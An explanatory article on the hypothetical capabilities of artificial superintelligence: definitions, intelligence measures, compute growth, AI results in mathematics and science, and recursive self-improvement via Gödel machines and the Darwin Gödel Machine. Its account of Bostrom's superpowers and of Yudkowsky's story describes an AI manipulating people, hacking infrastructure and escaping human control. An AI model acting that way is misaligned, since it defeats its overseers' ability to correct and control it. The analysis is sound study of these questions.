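# What an artificial superintelligence could do: research, self-improvement, copying itself and control of computing power

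## What superintelligence means and how claims about it can be judged

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on almost all tasks. No such system exists. People who expect one say it could do science far faster than humans, improve its own design, run and spread copies of itself, command much of the world's computing power, influence people, break into computers and build things. Some of these claims extend what AI systems already do, while others rest on argument alone. Telling them apart requires a fixed definition of superintelligence, a rule for grading evidence and some machine learning vocabulary.

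### Two definitions

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning of any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about. This excludes systems with a single superhuman talent, such as a chess program. The definition doesn't specify which humans set the standard or how wide a margin counts as "greatly". A machine that beat the best individual specialist in every field might qualify, and so might a far more capable one that beat all the specialists working together.

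*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a stricter and more specific standard. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI has to exceed what large groups of experts can achieve, across virtually all tasks. The report illustrates this with a contest in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem, and the AI system has to reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time (one year) or less. Ten thousand experts working for ten years would put in 100,000 expert-years, roughly the effort of a whole specialised research field.

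The human team in this contest may use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the bar would rise as people's tools improved, and in the extreme case the team could first invent a superintelligence and then give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining a system as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves the results. They decided against this definition because it could set the bar much higher, and because people might wrongly conclude that they would have no role left, when they would still be needed to direct the system toward results they find worthwhile.

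From here on, "superintelligence" has the stricter meaning. The test concerns results, so the system's internal organisation does not matter, and any of the following kinds could in principle pass it. Bostrom distinguishes a collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work in parallel, from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to his book, explains the difference. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Eric Drexler described a looser arrangement, a broad set of AI services that includes the development of new services and has no single self-improving agent at its centre.

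### Intelligence as a matter of degree

Both definitions set a threshold somewhere above human performance. Neither threshold is sharp, and Genewein and colleagues argue that it does not need to be, because intelligence lies on a continuum. They base this argument on a mathematical measure called the Legg-Hutter score. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started with the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula.

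An agent, in their framework, is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with an observation and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Almost any test or problem fits this mould. The score of an agent, written π, is then:

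Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment in E, giving simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description.

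The weights must differ because equal weights are mathematically impossible with infinitely many environments. The weighting also builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter count this preference for the simpler pattern as part of intelligence.

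Their ranking of some simple agents shows how the score works. An agent that acts at random does badly in almost every environment. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world-class chess, also scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher than Deep Blue, and a version that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the maximum score by definition. Any improvement in any environment raises the total a little, and no point on the scale marks where human-level intelligence ends and superintelligence begins.

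The score has serious defects as a measure. Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can overturn the ranking. They gave heavy weight to a world in which any departure from one chosen pattern of behaviour leads to zero reward for ever. That pattern then scores close to the best possible, however foolish it otherwise looks. With a different reference machine, AIXI itself can score near the bottom. The paper, co-written by one of the score's inventors, concludes that the score is "entirely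 subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those below 100 bits decides the score almost completely.

The formula makes sense of "more intelligent" without treating the human level as a ceiling. It cannot show that a particular system is superintelligent, and Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use it literally. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related complaint that Bostrom's book moves between three conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable along a single dimension. These two can diverge, as they do when Deep Blue's successors gain skill at one thing and not at others. Assessing each ability separately avoids much of this problem.

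### Weights, training and compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, which sets the weights, a computer shows the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In later stages, the network attempts tasks, and the computer adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts went.

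The finished model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a finished model is called inference, and each running copy is called an instance. A developer can run many instances of the same weights at once.

Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which people count in chips or arithmetic operations. Developers can get a better model by buying more chips or by finding methods that achieve more with the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. In 2012 a network called AlexNet made a famous advance in recognising images. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to match it has since fallen by a factor of about three each year.

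Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that keeps the same chips but makes its methods three times as efficient has tripled its effective compute. For the industry as a whole, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending on hardware, and algorithms 3 times as efficient. The result is 11.25, which they round down to a factor of ten a year. They warn that each input is uncertain, and one estimate they cite for the algorithmic gain is about sixfold.

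### Bostrom's six superpowers

The sixth chapter of Bostrom's book gives the classic list of what a superintelligence might do, made up of six "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading guide, summarises them and their uses.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition |
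| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people's choices, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Taking hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for its other plans |

Bostrom chose these six because they would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world, which is why the list includes hacking but not medicine. The six are also linked. An AI with strong research skills might use them to build social skills it lacked at the start, so intelligence amplification is a possible route to the other five.

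Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, which would include any other advanced AI systems. The DeepMind definition requires much less, so a superintelligence need not have any superpower in Bostrom's sense. For example, a system could outdo thirty thousand of the best security researchers, and so meet the DeepMind definition for hacking, while the world's other defenders and their own AI tools still held it off.

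### Capability, inclination, permission and access

A capability is what a system can do if it tries and has the access it needs. Inclination is whether it would try. Permission is what its developer, its operator or the law allows it to do. Access is what it can reach, such as a network connection, money or a laboratory.

A model may be able to find security flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, yet never break into anything in everyday use because its developer trains it to refuse such requests, offers the full version only to approved customers, and tests it on a machine with no internet connection. The model still has the capability, and anyone who obtained the weights and trained the refusals away could use it. US policy has also distinguished between what a model can do and what its safeguards allow. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce,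 has worked with a definition of "dual-use foundation models" that covers models able to assist with weapons of mass destruction, power offensive cyber operations or evade human control. A model meets the definition even if it has technical safeguards meant to keep users from using the dangerous ability.

The distinction complicates testing because a test records behaviour. Legg and Hutter remark that nobody could observe an agent's intelligence if the agent had no wish to use it. A system that fails a test may therefore have lacked the ability, declined to use it, or lacked a tool it needed. Success is easier to interpret, provided the system had not already seen the answers.

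Bostrom's larger argument depends on treating these questions separately. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map published by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists the superpower thesis separately from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent system's abilities do not determine its goals. A reader can therefore accept either thesis and doubt the other. But under the map's version of the superpower thesis, the AI has the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on earth. This combines a claim about ability with a claim about access, and the claim about access needs its own evidence.

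### Four grades of support

Nobody can test a system that does not exist, but claims about it can have better or worse support. Four grades cover the range.

A claim about what a superintelligence could do is shown if an existing system has already done it. In 2026 OpenAI used a model to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Genewein and colleagues list this among the year's results. The claim that AI can do original mathematics is therefore shown. A superintelligence would by definition be at least as capable as current systems, so it could do whatever they can do.

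Other claims follow from known properties of software and hardware. No one has copied a superintelligence, but one that ran on digital computers would consist of a program and a memory state, both of which computers can copy without loss. A copy would therefore start with everything the original had learned. This inference assumes a digital system but doesn't depend on a forecast about AI progress. Each copy would need its own hardware.

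A projected claim rests on a model with measured inputs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for ten years, it grows by a factor of ten billion. Genewein and colleagues point out that for every instance that can run today, there could then hypothetically be more instances than there are people on earth. The growth rates come from data on the past decade, but it is an assumption that they will continue for another. Errors in the growth rate also compound. If effective compute grew fivefold a year instead, it would grow by a factor of about ten million over ten years, a thousand times less.

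Speculative claims are supported by argument but not by measurement. Examples include claims about swarms of microscopic robots that rearrange matter at will, and about Dyson spheres, which are structures built around a star to capture its energy. Genewein and colleagues say neither feat can be taken for granted, even if AI progress continues far beyond the human level. A speculative claim may still be true, because the grade describes how much support the claim has today, not how likely it is.

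Many popular claims combine parts with different grades of support. For example, "A superintelligence would run billions of copies of itself" combines an implied claim about copying with a projected claim about hardware, so the sentence is only as well supported as the weaker of the two.

### Two common errors

The AI models of 2026 have trouble with continual learning (learning after training has ended), tasks that involve very long inputs, and robust planning, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible often point to weaknesses like these, but to show that one of them is a permanent limit, they need a reason that would also apply to later systems.

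Some such reasons exist, and some apply more widely than others. One hypothesis, the "abstraction barrier", is that systems trained on human concepts cannot discover new concepts from raw data. If it is right, it limits only one way of building AI. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence makes a broader argument that intelligence is bounded because uncertainty grows so fast in any forecast that extra computing power is useless beyond a certain horizon. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits exist, as in long-range weather forecasting, but replies that this does not show humans are close to them. Forecasting tournaments give this reply some support. The best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, so the others, at least, were well short of the limit.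 It is unknown how much further forecasts could improve on those of the best participants.

A superintelligence would still have limits. The term is defined by comparison with experts, and a system could do better than them and still fail. It might produce the best six-month weather forecast ever made and still be wrong about most days. At noughts and crosses, it could only draw against a careful child. Genewein and colleagues state that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics, logic and the time that experiments take would also limit it.

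*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans a great gain in power over the physical world. Davis answers that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse. The elephant has a much larger brain but does not control the mouse's world.

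The limits of physics and logic do not settle most concrete questions either. Genewein and colleagues list such limits, but acknowledge that it is hard to predict from any of them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a complete human brain.

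## Scientific and mathematical research

Much of the argument that a superintelligence would be powerful depends on its ability to do research. If an AI system could do science far faster than people, it could use that research to design better chips, medicines or machines.

Scientific research involves choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, deriving its consequences, testing them and judging whether the result matters. General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, involved all five. Einstein wanted a theory of gravity that fitted his earlier work on light and motion. His hypothesis was that mass curves space and time. From it he derived a small drift in Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers had already measured but Newton's theory could not explain. He also predicted that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth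 of a degree. Astronomers tested this prediction during a solar eclipse in 1919, and physicists later rebuilt cosmology around the theory.

### Mathematical proof

AI has advanced furthest at deriving consequences, above all in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or about 6% of the problems posed, all of which professional mathematicians had left unsolved. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

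The results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of three hours of computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each fully solved problem cost between $2,000 and $17,000, less than a mathematician's annual salary.

The most celebrated result in the batch, which took more computing than the rest, concerned the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which the function equals zero), which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says they are all on the centre line, at 1/2. Before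 October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

The position of the zeros limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. Leaving aside some slowly growing factors, the October result limits the error to about x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, these limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million.

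On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had confirmed every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge says he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

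djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, set the year's results against the historical record by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. The recent rate is therefore more than 60 times the earlier average. AI systems solved some of the problems alone, and people solved others with heavy AI assistance. Part of the surge may be a one-off, because AI companies turned a new tool on a stock of problems that had built up over decades. The ones still open may be harder for it.

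It is less clear whether AI has sped up discovery in general. Cunningham and Rush (2026) examined this question for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, using public records of discoveries over time in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Their note came out in August, before the October release and the Riemann proof. It also covers fields where discoveries are fairly easy to date and count. Counting them would be much harder in medicine, where it can take years to learn whether a finding holds up.

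### Why mathematics is the easiest case

Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. It works the same way whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof. Mathematicians first used it for their own work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts how, in 2021, they used it to confirm a complicated new proof for Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation.

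During an AI model's training, a proof checker can grade huge numbers of attempted proofs without a human marker. After training, the model can still be useful if most of its attempts are wrong, because the checker can reject those with very little computation.

Research on human experts also suggests that feedback matters. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions, which found that mathematicians, chess masters and weather forecasters develop real expertise, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts often do little better than novices, however long they practise. The first group gets quick, clear feedback on similar tasks, but an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a judgement was right. Sotala expects the same constraint to apply to AI, since a system can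 only learn regularities that exist and that its feedback reveals. If so, success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will succeed in fields where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written in code, but experts still have to check that the code expresses the theorem they had in mind (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). This is usually far less work than checking the proof. The formal statement of OpenAI's October result on the zeta function, for example, is nine lines long. However, only 42% of the problems in that release came with a complete Lean proof, so mathematicians have to check the other proofs by reading them.

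Some of physics resembles mathematics in this respect. In 2026 an Anthropic model completed a notoriously long calculation in quantum field theory, the theory of elementary particles. A physicist writing on the blog collection Planet Musings called it a significant accomplishment that surprised the experts. He added that it was in a sense a mathematics problem, and that he knew of no fundamental new insight into physics that had come from it.

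### Questions, new ideas and significance

People have already chosen famous open problems, stated them precisely and judged them important, so the mathematical results of 2026 provide little evidence about whether AI can do those parts of research. People decided which 4,000 problems OpenAI's model would attempt, and Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student.

The evidence on new ideas is better, although it has changed quickly. The essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) sorted AI's mathematical results into two kinds: counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. The view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples has not lasted. Counterexamples account for 78 of the 372 problems in the October release, or 21%, and djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems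 they make up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The point about known techniques has held up better. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of open problems for testing AI, states that progress up to mid-2026 used existing ideas, often in creative and unexpected ways. In May, for example, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The counterexample used deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory that researchers had not been using on such problems. The October proof about the zeta function included a new sieve (a tool for counting primes), but its main contribution was making two existing methods work together.

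Combining known methods can be original work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick of his that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He had used it successfully in several unexpected places, and OpenAI's model used it in two "deeply creative" solutions to problems that he says could hardly be further apart. Sauer also repeats a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. By that standard, much human mathematics is recombination too. It is uncertain whether a model can invent a technique as new as calculus was.

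Hypotheses in other sciences are harder to assess because no checker can confirm them. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that hold "tournaments" between hypotheses about new medical uses for existing drugs. Such a system can generate and rank many plausible ideas, but the treatment it ranks first still has to work in patients.

People still make most of the judgements about which problems are significant. Epoch AI relies on a board of mathematicians to sort its open problems by importance. AI models have produced a rival ranking of the top 500 problems in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues report that the October release solved 90 of them. A model that agrees with such a list knows what mathematicians care about, but it might still fail to recognise the importance of something no one has thought about yet.

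A correct result can also have less value than its fame suggests. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. Its model had proved that, under a suitable outside force, the flow these equations describe can break down in a finite time. Early rumours said the company had solved the equations themselves, which would have meant understanding turbulence, but the proof did not do that. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have not learned why.

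In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects practical benefits to depend on such understanding. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He acknowledges that people could also let AI models understand and apply the ideas. A superintelligence might then use theorems that no human understands, though its users would have to judge its work by whether it succeeded.

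### Laboratory science

AI learns much of its biology from experiments. Genewein and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at that single task, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. Researchers also use AI to design new proteins that bind to a target molecule, an early step in developing many drugs. No program can confirm that such a design works the way Lean can confirm a proof, so a laboratory has to make the protein and test it.

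A low success rate matters little when tests are cheap. If each design has an independent 10% chance of success, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one that binds, although in practice some targets are harder than others. Testing that many designs would be ruinously expensive if each test were a clinical trial.

The delay is longest in clinical trials. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but still had to test it in patients like any other drug. A Phase 3 trial, usually the last and largest stage before approval, commonly lasts one to four years. For a disease like this one, doctors have to follow patients long enough to see whether the drug slows it, and faster thinking does not make the disease progress faster. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test. A system that designed it instantly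 would cut the total from ten years to six, making the whole process less than twice as fast.

A superintelligence could also speed up testing by choosing experiments that reveal more, running many at once, or replacing some with computer simulations. Genewein and colleagues accept that simulation helps where it is precise enough, but say it may not be for systems such as living organisms, economies and the weather. Experiments on those systems have to run in real time. How much this would slow a superintelligence depends partly on how many experiments it would need, and people disagree sharply about that.

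### How much a mind could learn from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the best-known case that a superintelligence would need very few observations. It tells a story about a world much like ours, except that the average person has an IQ of 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim that people read as binary code. The flickering stops after about six weeks and some four million bits, or about half a megabyte. The message turns out to be a single picture from a universe with different physics, and the next picture arrives ten years later.

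Scientists spend the decade between pictures analysing every regularity in them. They work out the likely number of dimensions in the other universe from the first picture. The second shows objects in motion, and they use the third to see how the motion changes and correct their theory of that universe's physics. Later pictures look almost exactly as they expect. They discover that the aliens sending the pictures are rather dim and live very slowly. Humans learn to manipulate the aliens, break into their computers and have a laboratory build tiny machines, all in three of the aliens' days, or half a billion years on Earth.

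A superintelligence would stand in the humans' place, and we would be the aliens. The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. Data can only rule out so much. Each new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses.
2. This limit is extremely generous. Ten well-chosen bits can separate about a thousand equally likely hypotheses, and twenty can separate a million. A single picture contains millions of bits, although many are redundant. Humans come nowhere near using all the information in what they see.
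3. The laws of physics are fairly simple, and mathematicians can develop the mathematics for them without any data. Riemann worked out his curved geometries decades before Einstein needed them. A thinker who searched through simple hypotheses could therefore reach the right one.
4. A civilisation of brilliant people with ten years to study each picture could do this, so a superintelligence could do it too.

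Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics".

The theory of AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, makes the second step more precise. AIXI predicts what it will observe using Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. As in the Legg-Hutter score, simpler hypotheses count for more, so one whose program is K bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−K). As data arrive, AIXI discards the hypotheses they contradict and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

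A simplified version shows how little data this can take. Suppose the world follows fixed rules with a K-bit description, and the predictor guesses each new bit by a weighted vote of the hypotheses that have not yet failed. Each wrong guess rules out hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so at most 2^(−n) is left after n mistakes. The true description never fails and keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so n cannot be larger than K. In a world with a 1,000-bit description, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs. Genewein and colleagues report that, in general, no other method makes fewer mistakes on average over all computable environments when simpler ones are given more weight.

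No computer can run this method, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power to improve steadily. Yudkowsky would bet that even a superintelligence could not come close to the limit, but the theory supports his claim that the limit is far above human performance.

However, the guarantee covers predictions of what the observer will see, and the observer may still not find the true laws. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same webcam pictures, no number of pictures can change their relative weights, so the simpler one will always have more weight, even if it is false.

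This is the main point of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, a reply by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. He or she agrees that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. It might infer that the world has three dimensions and contains solid objects, and that falling things accelerate. But later frames soon add little, and the twenty-first frame of a falling apple contains hardly anything that was not in the first twenty.

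The frames also fit many explanations of the fall. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a preference for simple theories counts against it. Two apples falling side by side look like evidence against Newton because they do not visibly move towards each other. At half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each of them several billion times harder.

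Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, but he needed 160-kilogram balls, a very sensitive balance and a closed case to keep out the wind. His experiment separated gravity from anything else that might move the balls. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's takes different evidence, such as centuries of observations of Mercury or photographs taken during an eclipse. To illustrate this, titotal invites readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics whose code contains neither theory of gravity.

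Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly because they assess different claims. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be among the hypotheses a superintelligence was considering, while titotal takes him to mean that it would give the theory a fairly high probability. The weaker claim is easier to accept but less useful, because the hypotheses would also include a vast number of false ones and the superintelligence could not yet rely on the true one. titotal is right about the stronger claim, because the frames do not contain enough information to single out Einstein's theory. AIXI is consistent with this, since even that ideal agent also chooses actions and would do experiments when it expected the knowledge to be useful.

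A superintelligence could read the whole scientific literature and reanalyse the data from millions of experiments, as titotal accepts. No one has measured how many undiscovered laws and cures could be found in those data, so claims that a superintelligence could skip most new experiments are speculative.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a way to partly test what AI could do in scientific research, *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026. Researchers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

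The date makes the test hard but fair. By 1911 physicists had Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, Riemann's geometry and precise measurements of Mercury's orbit, and they knew that objects of different weights fall at the same rate. Einstein had already used the resemblance between gravity and the effect of acceleration in a spaceship as a clue to a new theory. That same resemblance makes the webcam pictures so uninformative. But physicists did not yet have the new theory, and they had several other explanations for Mercury's drift, including an undiscovered planet, a cloud of dust near the Sun and a tiny change to Newton's formula. The system would have to decide that this small anomaly mattered, set aside the more obvious explanations and find a theory that gave the right figure without adjustment.

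This task differs from proving the Riemann hypothesis, where the statement to prove was already known. A pass would be the best evidence so far that AI can form deep scientific hypotheses on its own. The strength of that evidence would depend on how the researchers ran the test, since a single later textbook in the training data, or a hint in the instructions, could reveal the answer. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train current models, and the system might fail for lack of training data.

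Even a system that passed would still have needed an experiment. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight about half as much as his finished theory predicts, and only observation could decide between the two figures. Astronomers tried to measure the effect during an eclipse in Brazil in 1912, but rain prevented them. In 1914 war stopped a German expedition to Crimea. Astronomers did not get usable photographs until the eclipse of 1919.

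## Self-improvement: four things the word can mean

An AI system that is good at research could do research on AI itself, where most experiments need only computers. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps produce better AI, which then helps produce AI that is better still. People use the term for at least four activities, not all of which involve a program rewriting itself. An AI system can change the code and tools around a model, change the model's own weights, improve the data, chips and software that AI development depends on, or design and train a successor. These activities need different skills and kinds of access.

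Genewein and colleagues divide the subject another way, by analogy with how humans became more capable. Genetic improvement changes a system's design, including its code and hardware. Memetic improvement, which resembles human culture, adds reusable products of thought, such as tools, proofs and training data, so that later systems don't have to work things out again. Cooperative improvement comes from the division of labour. A group of specialists works more efficiently and puts the resources it saves into growing and specialising further. Einstein, for example, could not have found general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, even if he owned plenty of physics books.

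| What the AI improves | What changes | Closest DeepMind category |
|---|---|---|
| The code around a model | The program that runs the model and gives it tools | Genetic |
| Its own weights | The numbers learned in training | Memetic |
| The inputs to AI development | Data, chips and the software that runs on them | Memetic for data, genetic for the rest |
| A successor | A whole new model, perhaps with a new design | Both |

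Cooperative improvement has no row of its own because it could speed up any of the four. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much it will matter. Groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial.

### Rewriting code, with and without proof

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it fix a bug, developers wrap it in a program that shows it the relevant files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. This program, called a scaffold, is ordinary code, so a model that can program can also rewrite its own scaffold.

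The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out a much stricter version of the idea in 2003. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which is a numerical measure of success.
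2. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks while another searches systematically through possible proofs.
3. The search looks for a proof that switching to some new program would bring more expected utility than leaving the present one in charge.
4. When it finds one, the machine makes the switch. The new program can include a better way of searching for proofs.

If the machine keeps its present program, that program goes on searching for better rewrites. The machine therefore switches to a rewrite only if it can prove that waiting for a better one is not worthwhile.

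Genewein and colleagues point out that a Gödel machine requires complete knowledge of itself and is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine could miss rewrites that would help. A related theorem by Martin Löb implies that such a system cannot prove, in general, that everything its axioms prove is true. This makes it hard for the machine to approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms, because it cannot prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

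A more serious, practical obstacle is that nobody has axioms for proving that a change will help an agent. An extra tool for running tests may help one coding agent but confuse another that works with a different set-up. Its effect depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on. Proof remains useful for parts of a system with an exact specification. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as the old one, but nobody has defined "a better scientist" in a form that Lean could check.

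Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of the agents made so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
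3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent.

Over 80 rounds and about two weeks, the agents' success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had built themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best.

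Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Performance improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that the process in the full system was recursive, because the improved agents were better at improving agents. The archive also helped. In a version that kept only the latest agent, a single bad change held back everything that followed. In the full system, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

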